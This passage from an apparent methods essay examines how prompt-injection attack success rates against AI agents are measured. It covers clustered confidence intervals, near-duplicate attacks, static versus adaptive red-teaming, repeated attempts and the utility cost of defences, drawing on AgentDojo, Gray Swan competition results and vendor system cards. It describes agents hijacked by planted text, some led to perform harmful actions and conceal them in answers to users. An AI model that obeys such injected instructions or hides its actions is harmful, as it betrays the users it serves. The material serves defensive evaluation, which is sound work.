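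Treating related cases as independent can make the standard error much too small. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, a structure much like 72 scenarios run ten times each. For a real model, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 percentage points when he treated all 2,500 questions as independent and 1.62 points when he grouped the versions of each problem. The 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

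For clusters of equal size there is a convenient approximation:

Effective number = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same case. With 720 runs in groups of ten, the effective number is 720 if ρ is 0 and 72 if ρ is 1. If runs in the auto mode test were as closely related as MGSM's translations, the effective number would be about 200 and the upper bound about 1.5%. But ρ can't be estimated from the auto mode results, because all 720 are the same. Miller's formula also gives a standard error of zero in this case, and Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the clustered formula is unreliable with few clusters. Without other evidence about ρ, 4.1% is the safer bound to quote.

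Clustering also affects rates above zero. The 42 successful attacks on Codex in Auto-review mode could have come from as few as 5 scenarios (7%), where the attacks nearly always worked, or as many as 42 (58%), where each attack worked once in ten tries. The Wilson interval around 5.83% runs from 4.3% to 7.8% if the 720 runs are independent, and from 2.3% to 13.8% if the effective number of runs is 72. Publishing the number of successes in each scenario would show how clustered they were.

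Distinct cases can still be related. Each of AgentDojo's 35 attacker goals appears in many of its 949 cases, and attacks with the two-part Travel goal failed with every user task. If an agent resisted all 949 attacks, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.3% if the cases were independent, but 8.2% if the outcome depended only on the goal. The right bound is probably between these, and a report can narrow the range by giving results for each task and goal.

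Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors and warns that ignoring clusters can make models appear to differ when they do not. The auto mode announcement gives no confidence intervals.

### Attacks outside the tested set

All these bounds assume that the tested scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that matter. The 4.1% bound covers attacks that the same testers might have produced in the same way. It does not cover an attacker who uses another technique or enters through a route that the scenarios left out, and testing more scenarios of the same kind would not change this.

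Anthropic's other tests show that auto mode has no single failure rate, because the result depends on the choice of attacks. In one test, 1,053 paid testers each saw a dangerous command in an approval prompt. The testers refused it 143 times, while auto mode blocked it 937 times and let it through 116 times. In another, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These higher rates do not contradict the zero, because these tests presented harmful actions to the classifier directly, whereas an injection has to mislead the model first.

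Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks behind the 7% or say how many different commands the 1,053 testers saw. That many testers is enough to estimate fairly precisely how often people refuse such commands, with an interval from 11.6% to 15.8%. But if the study used only a few commands, the 89% for auto mode would be based on those few alone.

A day after the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval requests but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result. Later in August, Willison reported a researcher's claim to have got past auto mode 80% of the time with a different kind of attack. Four successes in five runs would produce that percentage, with an exact 95% interval from 28% to 99%. Three successes in five would give an interval from 15% to 95%. Five runs can show that an attack works, but they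 give only a rough idea of how often.

### Near-duplicate attacks

Some reports give the number of attacks found instead of the number of cases tested. A red team, a group or program that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, may report thousands of successful injections, but many of them may be the same attack with different wording.

The number of cases depends on what testers count as a duplicate. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) analyses an online game in which players attack one another's defences. The game's 563,349 attack records contain 271,378 distinct texts, ignoring capitalisation and spacing. Grouping modified versions of the same text left 121,226 families, about a fifth of the number of records. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious add-ons for agents, removing identical copies eliminated 852 records, but ignoring minor differences in the text merged only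 23 more.

Two texts can also share hardly any words and still work in the same way. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) combined twenty public datasets and had 444,498 attack instructions left after removing exact copies. It sorted attacks into six classes by how the text misleads the model, and found that attacks usually combine techniques from only a few of these classes. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of published attacks, counts two attacks as distinct only if they differ materially in a respect such as their causal mechanism, the part of the system they target or the access they require. New wording or a different victim model is not enough. The survey found 284 attacks under this rule.

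*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) examined how near-duplicates affect a defence. The researchers ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small open-weight models on 560 cases from *AgentDyn* and kept every attack that worked. Against the Qwen3-4B model, PISmith collected 7,132 successful attacks covering only 385 different cases, and RL-Hammer collected 4,282 covering only 187, so each collection had roughly 20 successful attacks per case.

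To compare the attacks' methods rather than their wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, without details such as names and account numbers. They converted the descriptions into numerical vectors and calculated a "dictionary" of 32 basic strategies that could be combined to approximate every description. Another model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained attacks from outside the collection. A collection that kept gaining new strategies should explain more and more of these unseen attacks.

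For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early stages. Both tools try to encourage variety by rewarding differences in wording, but a tool can vary its wording without finding a new strategy. The study does not establish how many distinct attacks remained. The researchers set the number of strategies at 32 after considering 16 and 64, and the score measures coverage, so neither figure is a count of distinct attacks.

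The researchers next trained the models to resist the collected attacks and tested them on 40 AgentDojo cases with three new attacks. The table shows how many cases were lost to the most successful of the three. The last column is for the researchers' own tool, PIPETTE-Red, which is rewarded for successful attacks that its existing dictionary cannot explain.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
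|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised training | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith had the larger collection for both models, yet training on it left the agent more vulnerable in three of the four comparisons. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests asking vendors who cite thousands of successful attacks how many were the same one. The question is sensible, but "three of four" overstates the evidence that near-duplicates weaken training. Two of the three differences are only one or two cases. The third, 19 cases against 11, is 20 percentage points, with an interval from about −1 to +39 points if the two sets of results are treated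 as independent. The agents faced the same 40 cases, so comparing the results case by case could be more decisive.

The results for PIPETTE-Red are more consistent. Its collections were the largest, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama, and training on them produced the fewest hijacked cases every time. A large collection therefore does not make training less effective if it is varied. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the grading model against human judgements, and that low coverage may not be the only reason for the differences. They chose the 40 cases because simpler attacks had already succeeded on them against undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates would probably be lower on a random sample.

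*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers a way to put a number on redundancy. It was designed for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, and it measures how many component techniques two prompts share, ignoring those that all the prompts have in common. If every prompt has equal weight and the average similarity between pairs is *r*, its formula reduces to:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

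This has the same form as the approximation for repeated runs. With an average similarity of 0.1, a collection of 7,132 attacks would have an effective number of about 10, and adding thousands more of the same kind would barely change it. The value of 0.1 is only assumed, but the example shows why the size of a collection is a poor measure of its breadth.

### What to print

A percentage on its own cannot be converted back into any of these counts. A report should print the numerator and the denominator, the number of distinct cases, the number of runs per case, any exclusions, and an interval with the method used to calculate it. For the auto mode test, the entries would be:

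| Item | Claude models, auto mode | GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 0 | 42 |
| Total runs | 720 per model | 720 |
| Distinct scenarios | 72 | 72 |
| Runs per scenario | 10 | 10 |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 0 | not published; between 5 and 42 |
| Distinct attack techniques | not published | not published |
| Excluded scenarios or runs | not published | not published |
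| 95% interval, cautious version | 0 to 4.1% (one-sided) | 2.3% to 13.8% |

A report needs to state how many cases were excluded and why, because even a few exclusions can greatly change the result. Suppose testers start with 80 scenarios, discard 8 that did not run properly, and see no successful attacks in the other 72. If all 8 discarded attacks would have succeeded, the success rate across the original 80 would have been 10%, more than twice the upper bound calculated from the 72. Scoring the broken runs as stopped attacks would hide the problem.

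The most useful addition is a file with one row per run, listing the scenario, the attack text's identifier and the outcome. Testers who need to keep the attacks secret can replace the names of scenarios and texts with codes. Readers can then recalculate the interval using the clusters they think appropriate, and see whether 42 successes came from 5 scenarios or from 42.

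## How hard the attacker tried

One common defence puts markers around outside text so that the model can recognise it as data. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where one of the benchmark's stock attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time and another 41.7%. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured success rates in their own set-up as low as 1% with stock attacks and above 95% with attacks adapted to the defence.

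An attack success rate therefore belongs to a defence and an attack together, and a report has to describe both. For the attack, it needs five items:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Type | Static or adaptive and, if adaptive, which model and defence the attacker adapted to |
| Attempts | The number of tries per case, and whether each try used a new text |
| Information | What the attacker could see, such as the user's request, the tools, the defence or the agent's responses |
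| Effort | Computing time, queries to the model or hours of human work |
| Counting rule | Whether one success breaks a case, or every attempt counts separately |

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, distinguish static attackers, who write the text beforehand and never query the target, from adaptive attackers, who watch how the deployed agent behaves and revise the text. An attacker who sends texts from a fixed list, whatever the agent does, is still static even if the list contains a thousand texts.

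### From static to adaptive attacks

CAISI compared known attacks with new ones on a single model, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for it, using a random subset of AgentDojo's Workspace tasks, and tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest known attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the strongest new one in 81%.

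The team tested the attacks on held-out tasks, so the 81% success rate can't come from fitting them to quirks of the test cases. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so the red team didn't need detailed knowledge of each one. But CAISI doesn't report how many attacks the team tried or how long it spent, so readers can't tell how much effort the 81% took.

Nasr and colleagues did something similar for twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work from three automated methods and human red-teaming. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, whereas most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Over 500 people took part in the human red-teaming and found 265 successful attacks on the marker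 defence and 178 on a defence that repeats the user's request. Without the number of attempts, those counts don't show which defence was easier to break.

This work shows that the original evaluations were too weak. It doesn't rank the defences, and Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable. They used each defence's original test where they could. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

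In a June 2026 paper, He and colleagues tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B against static attacks and six adaptive ones. The highest attack success rate for each defence averaged 21.7% among the static attacks and 41.8% among the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B the gap was smaller, 11.5 percentage points instead of 20.1.

However, the two averages come from different cases. The static figure uses 420 cases, while the adaptive one uses a "vulnerable subset" of 40, because running every adaptive attack on all the cases would have been too expensive. The static rate of 21.7% means about 91 successes. If all 91 fell in the more vulnerable half of the cases, the static rate in that half would be 43%, slightly above the adaptive average. That assumption is extreme, but without static results on the same 40 cases, readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the attacks and how much from the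 choice of cases.

Taking the highest of six results also raises the reported success rate. If six attacks each had a true success rate of 35% and were tested on 40 cases, the best result would average roughly 45%, assuming chance affected each result independently. A report that gives only the best attack should therefore say how many others the testers tried.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared platform on which researchers can combine any attack, defence and dataset. One of its attacks uses feedback from the defence to revise its text, and this attack got past many of the defences tested. Most of the platform's own tasks involve answering questions or summarising documents, so the results apply less directly to agents that use tools.

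Geng and colleagues classify eight earlier benchmarks, including AgentDojo, as static. The attacks supplied with AgentDojo are static, but CAISI used the same benchmark for an adaptive test. The label "static" or "adaptive" therefore applies to individual results rather than to a benchmark as a whole.

### One filter, three stages

Bhagwatkar and colleagues proposed a defence in which a second model cleans tool outputs. AgentDojo's standard attacks had a 0% success rate against it. The researchers then attacked it in three stages on the Slack suite, moving a case to the next stage only if the previous stage's attack had failed. Stage 1 used a stock attack. Stage 2 used seven prepared texts that rely more on deception than on open commands. In stage 3, a language model that knew about the defence revised the attack over ten rounds, using feedback from earlier tries.

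They ran the same test on PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find injections and delete them:

| Defence | Stage 1 | Added in stage 2 | Added in stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning model | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |

Both the 0% and the 30% are correct for the cleaning model. Stock attacks against undefended GPT-4o worked best on the Slack suite, so the 30% may overstate the risk elsewhere. But the first stage also ran on Slack, so the attacks, not the suite, caused the rise from 0% to 30%.

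The stage 3 column can mislead, because each percentage is a share of all cases, including those already lost. PromptArmor had only 28% of its cases left at the start of stage 3 and lost an eighth of them. The cleaning model had 87.5% left and lost a fifth. Bhagwatkar and colleagues write that the cleaning model had a non-trivial attack success rate only in stage 3, yet their results show a rate of 12.5% in stage 2, which used a less familiar set of static texts and no adaptive attacks.

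### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 minus the chance that all *k* fail:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report published with the model in July 2026, gives results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which came from a human competition and had worked across several models. The attacks are strong but fixed, so the test is static.

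Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen. The formula gives 3.0% for fifteen. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since any rate that rounds to 0.2% would give at least 2.2%. Results for other models and tests also fall short of the formula, including an older Gray Swan benchmark covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*:

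| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan 2026 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan 2026 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, Gray Swan 2026 | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
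| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |

The main reason is probably that some cases are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always works in one scenario and never works in another, the average success rate is 50% after one attempt and still 50% after a hundred, but the formula gives 75% after two. CAISI tested five attacker goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Some had success rates well above the 57% average, and others were far below it.

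A single weak scenario could account for both of Opus 5's results. If attacks could work in only one of the 28 scenarios, with a 5.3% chance per attempt, the average success rate across all 28 would be 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after fifteen. That average could never exceed 3.6% (1 in 28), whereas the formula gives 18% after a hundred attempts. The real pattern may be different, and finding it would require results for each scenario.

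An adaptive attack could do better than the formula predicts, because an attacker who studies each failure may have a better chance on the next attempt. Even a static attacker's attempts can be related, since a text that has failed once on a case is likely to fail there again.

The Opus 5 card also has three tests that Anthropic calls adaptive. For these it reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. These are the results with extended thinking and no added safeguards:

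| Test and model | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 67.5% |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | 66.1% |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (8.5%) | 31.4% |
| Browser, Sonnet 5 | 10 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 (7.0%) | 8.9% |

The share of attempts that succeeded is nearly the same in the first two rows, but attackers broke about a third of the coding scenarios and only one computer use scenario. All 15 successes in 2,800 computer use attempts came from that scenario. In the browser test, Opus 5 looks four times as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 when measured by attempts, but only slightly more vulnerable when measured by scenarios.

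The choice of measure can decide whether a safeguard appears to help. When Anthropic added a check on tool results to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Both changes could be due to chance, but a developer who published only one of them could describe the experiment as a small improvement or a setback.

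The browser results probably also explain the figure of less than 0.08% on Anthropic's help page for its browser agent. The attacker made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 with auto mode on, and succeeded in one scenario. One success in 1,290 attempts is 0.078%.

VentureBeat reported that when the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% at the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. The two rates at 200 attempts match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number used in the later computer use test. If Anthropic also used 14 scenarios in the earlier test, the safeguards stopped the attacks in three of them.

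Which measure matters depends on the attacker. For someone who targets one company and can keep trying, a single success is enough, so the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Someone who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes gets one attempt at each, so the average success rate matters. At a rate of 0.2%, that attacker can expect about two victims, whether or not the attempts are independent.

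### What the attackers knew

An attacker who knows the user's request and the exact tool call to aim for has an easier job than one who has to guess them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition behind the Gray Swan benchmark, in which 464 people attacked 13 models over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. Participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and see which tools the agent had used, but not the tools' full definitions. They also knew the target action and saw the agent's response to each attempt.

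The resulting rates are not a reliable upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, although Dziemian and colleagues call them one because real attackers usually know less than the participants. The rates average over all participants, including beginners, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. An expert working alone might succeed more often than the average, even with less information.

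The competition's success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants had 271,588 exchanges with the models and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by all exchanges, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%. The lower figure better reflects the attackers' effort, but it counts every unsubmitted exchange as a failure.

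The success rule was stricter than in most tests. In 32 of the competition's 41 scenarios, the agent had to perform the harmful action and conceal it in its final answer to the user. In seven others only the action counted, and in two only the answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, the action occurred in about 16% of attempts, and the overall success rate was 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the least vulnerable, the overall rate was 0.5%, and fewer than a quarter of the harmful actions also met the concealment rule. Counting the action alone would raise Opus 4.5's rate to about 2%, which is probably the more useful figure for users concerned about harms such as deleted files.

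Even the 0.5% is little comfort, because it came from about 12,000 attempts, which broke 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Attackers broke all 37 when the target was Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that participants found at least one successful attack against every model. That finding alone can't separate the strongest model from the weakest, because each model faced thousands of attempts, and CAISI notes that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between them.

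*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), a summary for Gray Swan, reports that more effort always produced more successful attacks, with no sign of a plateau. This refers to the total number of successes, which rose roughly in line with attempts. Attackers could reuse a text that had worked, so the rise doesn't mean that they kept breaking new scenarios. One participant submitted a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that covered 21 scenarios and nine models.

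After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues saved 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on every model as a static test. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the saved attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would have had a perfect score on a benchmark made only from the Qwen3 VL attacks, so researchers should report which models the attacks in a static test came from.

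The same problem affects comparisons in the Opus 5 card. Anthropic warns that the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable, because that model was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks. Some of the card's adaptive tests are also only partly adaptive. In the coding test, an automated attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, then attacked Opus 5. It had more practice on the scenarios than a real attacker would have, but less on Opus 5 than an attacker who had trained against it.

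### The cost of adaptive tests

Developers have good reasons to prefer static tests. AgentDojo has 949 cases, so making 200 attempts on each would take 189,800 runs instead of 949. Some automated methods need even more computation. Nasr and colleagues describe one that makes 256,000 queries to optimise a single ending of 20 tokens. Human testers are also expensive, and some are much better than others.

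Adaptive results are also hard to compare. If one team breaks defence A in 30% of cases and another breaks defence B in 60%, the second team may have been more skilled. This problem affects Anthropic's card, which warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security but uses such a set for its only comparison with other companies' models. Its adaptive tests cover only Claude models. On the fixed set, Anthropic ran the Claude models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some.

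Results on a fixed set of attacks also stop being comparable when the tested system changes. In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic calls the model its most robust so far on the Gray Swan benchmark. In that test, a classifier could pass requests to the older Opus 4.8, whereas Opus 5 had faced the attacks alone.

These are reasons to limit an adaptive test, and a limit is easy to state. The attack in *PIArena* shows how. It rewrites a text in ten ways, tries *N* versions of each, and then revises ten of them for up to *K* rounds with two queries per revision. The most it can use on one case is:

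Maximum queries = 10N + 20K

With five versions and ten rounds, for example, the limit is 250 queries. Another team can give its attacker the same limit against a different defence. For a fair comparison, the attacker also has to adapt to each defence separately, because attacks developed against one defence and reused on another would favour the second.

Testers with a fixed number of runs can also make fewer attempts per case to cover more cases. With 8,000 runs, they can make 200 attempts on each of 40 cases, as in Anthropic's coding test, or 10 attempts on each of 800. Developers learn more about persistent attackers from the first option, while the second gives a narrower confidence interval for the average case. If testers reported success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, instead of only at the end, readers could compare tests with different limits.

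Nasr and colleagues would not accept survival within such a limit as proof of security. They consider a defence insecure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can break it in 24 hours, even if it withstands an hour's attack. Stating the limit doesn't answer that objection, but it makes clear to readers that a failed adaptive attack shows only that the defence withstood that amount of effort, not that it is secure.

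Static tests remain useful for checking whether an update has made an agent weaker against known attacks. A high attack success rate in one is strong evidence of a problem, because a determined attacker can use the same texts, but a low rate is much weaker evidence of security. The cleaning model's 0% could be labelled "static; one stock attack, one attempt per case; no adaptation to the defence". Its 30% would be labelled "staged, with an adaptive final stage; Slack suite only; up to 18 tries per case; attacker knew the defence; one success breaks a case". The maximum is 18 if the stock attack gets one try, the prepared texts seven and the final rounds ten.

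## What a defence costs in ordinary work

A defence that blocks every tool call has an attack success rate of 0% against static and adaptive attackers, however many attempts they make. But an agent with this defence can't read a mailbox or pay a bill, so nobody would use it.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents hold conversations with users and carry out their requests. Attacks succeeded 56.1% of the time against undefended GPT-4o. An injection classifier and a second model that cleans tool outputs each reduced this to 0%. But benign utility fell from 51.7% without a defence to 6.9% with the classifier, while it rose to 59.1% with the cleaning model.

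### Five kinds of cost

| Cost | What to measure on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|
| Lost tasks | Benign utility with and without the defence, on the same tasks |
| False alarms | Harmless items flagged, as a share of harmless items checked |
| Delay | Time per task, relative to the undefended agent |
| Tokens | All tokens used, including the defence's own, relative to the undefended agent |
| Approval requests | Requests to the user per 100 tasks |

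Testers who run the same tasks with and without a defence can count how many results change in each direction. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) compared an agent's answers to 200 questions with and without a filter on its memory. With the filter, four answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. The net gain was two correct answers, but a user who depended on one of the four would have noticed a loss.

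A false alarm rate needs a unit, because a detector may check tool outputs, tool calls or whole tasks. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless tool outputs and halts the agent at the first flag, then for a task with *m* outputs:

Chance of halting a harmless task = 1 − (1 − f)^m

This assumes that the flags are independent. With *f* at 10%, the detector would halt 31% of tasks with 3.5 outputs, the average number of steps in AgentDojo, and 53% of tasks with 7.1, the average in *AgentDyn*. Longer tasks may be one reason why classifiers did so badly on *AgentDyn*, the newer benchmark.

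The number of false positives a paper reports also depends on how it defines them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report none for their cleaning model. But when they examined nine ordinary tasks that the agent failed more often with the cleaning model, they found that the model had deleted information the agent needed in two of them, and a user would count both as false positives.

Delay is best measured without attacks, since that is how most users will experience it. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, did this for a defence that tries to avoid unnecessary work. Before a risky action, a small model estimates whether the user's request or some piece of outside text is driving the agent's choice. A larger model cleans the text only if the outside text has too much influence. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro on 115 shopping tasks, with an adaptive attacker:

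| Defence | Benign utility | Relative time without attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 1.00 | 88.9% |
| User's request repeated | 65.0% | 1.06 | 72.7% |
| PIGuard classifier | 55.1% | 1.16 | 5.6% |
| CausalArmor | 71.0% | 1.38 | 3.7% |

Kim and colleagues emphasise that CausalArmor keeps delay close to that of an undefended agent. In this test, however, it was the slowest of the four defences, at 38% over the baseline. It also lost the fewest tasks, so whether it disrupts ordinary work the least depends on how much the user minds waiting.

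Bhowmik prefers to measure overhead in tokens rather than time or money, because providers' rate limits inflate delays and prices change. A token count has to include the defence's own model calls. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program, used 2.82 times as many input tokens as the baseline, while their cleaning model used 0.51 times as many. It is odd that adding a second model would halve the input. Perhaps the cleaned outputs were much shorter, or perhaps the figure covers only the second model's tokens, in which case the total would be about 1.5 times the baseline.

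Average time and token use can understate the overhead of a detector that halts tasks, because halted tasks end early. If an undefended agent completes every task and a detector stops half of them midway, average token use falls by 25%, but tokens per completed task rise by 50%. Reporting time and tokens per completed task avoids this problem.

Benchmark results can hide how often an agent asks the user for approval. A benchmark that grants every request automatically records no burden on the user, and one that leaves requests unanswered counts them as failed tasks. *AgentDyn* instructed its agents not to ask at all. A report should state how the test handled approval requests and how often the agent made them, because each request takes a user's time and may achieve little. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, most testers let a dangerous command through.

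### Why utility under attack is no substitute

Many papers report utility under attack. A defence can beat the undefended agent on this measure and still do much worse than it without an attack, because the attack lowers the undefended agent's score. In the AgentDojo results of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, undefended GPT-4o completed 83.0% of tasks without an attack and 50.0% of cases with one. A defence that neutralised every attack but broke 30% of the tasks the agent could otherwise do would score about 58% in both conditions, which is about 8 points better than the undefended agent under attack and 25 points worse without one.

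The two measures also weight tasks differently. Benign utility can count each task once, while utility under attack counts it once for each attacker's goal. In version 1.2.1 of AgentDojo, that is 14 times for a Workspace task and 5 times for a Slack task.

Utility under attack does not measure the quality of a detector that halts the agent, because a better detector can score lower. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a classifier that checks each tool output and aborts the run if it finds an injection. A perfect detector of this kind would leave benign utility at 83.0% and reduce attack success to zero. It would also reduce utility under attack to nearly zero, because it would end almost every attacked run before the agent finished the user's task. A detector that missed every injection would leave utility under attack at 50.0%.

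A low score still means that anyone who can plant a text can stop the agent from working. That is a serious weakness for some agents, but the operator of an agent that makes payments may want it to stop when attacked. The score does not measure how well the agent works when nobody attacks.

### The AgentDojo results, arm by arm

The table shows how each defence changed the two utility measures in the comparison by Bhagwatkar and colleagues. Changes are in percentage points relative to the undefended agent, which had an attack success rate of 57.7%. An asterisk marks results they copied from other papers because they couldn't fully reproduce them.

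| Defence | Benign utility | Change in benign utility | Change in utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | 41.5% | −41.5 | −28.9 | 8.0% |
| User's request repeated | 85.5% | +2.5 | +17.2 | 27.8% |
| Markers around outside text | 71.7% | −11.4 | +5.6 | 41.7% |
| Only the tools the task needs | 73.1% | −9.9 | +6.3 | 6.8% |
| MELON* | 68.0% | −15.0 | −17.1 | 1.0% |
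| MELON-Aug* | 76.3% | −6.7 | +2.5 | 1.3% |
| PromptArmor* | not given | unknown | +18.7 | 0.5% |
| CaMeL* | 53.6% | −29.4 | +4.5 | 0.0% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | −13.0 | 0.0 | 18.2% |
| Cleaning model | 74.1% | −8.9 | +19.1 | 0.0% |
| Minimizer and cleaning model | 58.4% | −24.6 | +8.6 | 0.0% |

In six arms, benign utility fell while utility under attack rose. The clearest case is CaMeL, which lost 29 points of benign utility and gained 4.5 points of utility under attack.

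The classifier made the agent fail about four times as many additional tasks as restricting its tools did, for similar protection. Debenedetti and colleagues, who had tested the classifier earlier, blamed its false positives. Repeating the user's request was the only defence with a higher benign utility than the baseline, but more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded. Attacks succeeded more often against markers than against any other defence, and markers still appeared to lower benign utility by 11 points.

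The Minimizer removes data from outgoing tool calls if the task doesn't seem to need it. This helps against data theft, but it sometimes removed information that the task did need. Adding it to the cleaning model didn't improve security in this test, because the cleaning model already stopped every attack, and it lowered benign utility by a further 16 points. The combination might have helped against stronger attacks, which did get past the cleaning model.

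MELON compares the agent's decision with the one it would make without the user's request. The changes in MELON's row and the other copied rows are unreliable because the original tests may have had a different baseline. PromptArmor scores well under attack, but its row has no figure for benign utility, so its effect on ordinary work is unknown.

The problem probably extends to four rows without an asterisk. According to Bhowmik, the original AgentDojo results put the classifier's effect on GPT-4o at a fall from 69.0% to 41.5%. The second figure is identical to the one in the table. The margins of error in the first four rows also fit a test with 629 cases, the number in AgentDojo's first version, better than one with 949. If Bhagwatkar and colleagues took these rows from the original paper, the right baseline for them is 69.0%:

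| Defence | Change from 83.0% | Change from 69.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | −41.5 | −27.5 |
| User's request repeated | +2.5 | +16.5 |
| Markers around outside text | −11.4 | +2.7 |
| Only the tools the task needs | −9.9 | +4.1 |

Two of the four defences lower benign utility against one baseline but raise it against the other. The classifier lowers it substantially against both. Debenedetti and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that many defences increased benign utility, and suggested that these defences draw the model's attention back to the original instructions.

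### Ten attacks in 10,000 tasks

Whether a loss of 41.5 points is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an agent with GPT-4o's results handles 10,000 tasks, and attackers have planted text in 10 of them. For the classifier:

Hijacks prevented = 10 × (57.7% − 8.0%) ≈ 5

Ordinary tasks lost = 9,990 × (83.0% − 41.5%) ≈ 4,150

The agent therefore loses about 830 tasks for each hijack the classifier prevents, so the classifier is worth using only if one hijack is at least as bad as 830 lost tasks. If a person needs five minutes to do each lost task by hand, 830 tasks take about 69 hours. A company might accept this to prevent the theft of its payroll data, but probably not to prevent one unwanted calendar entry.

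For any attack rate *q*, the break-even point is:

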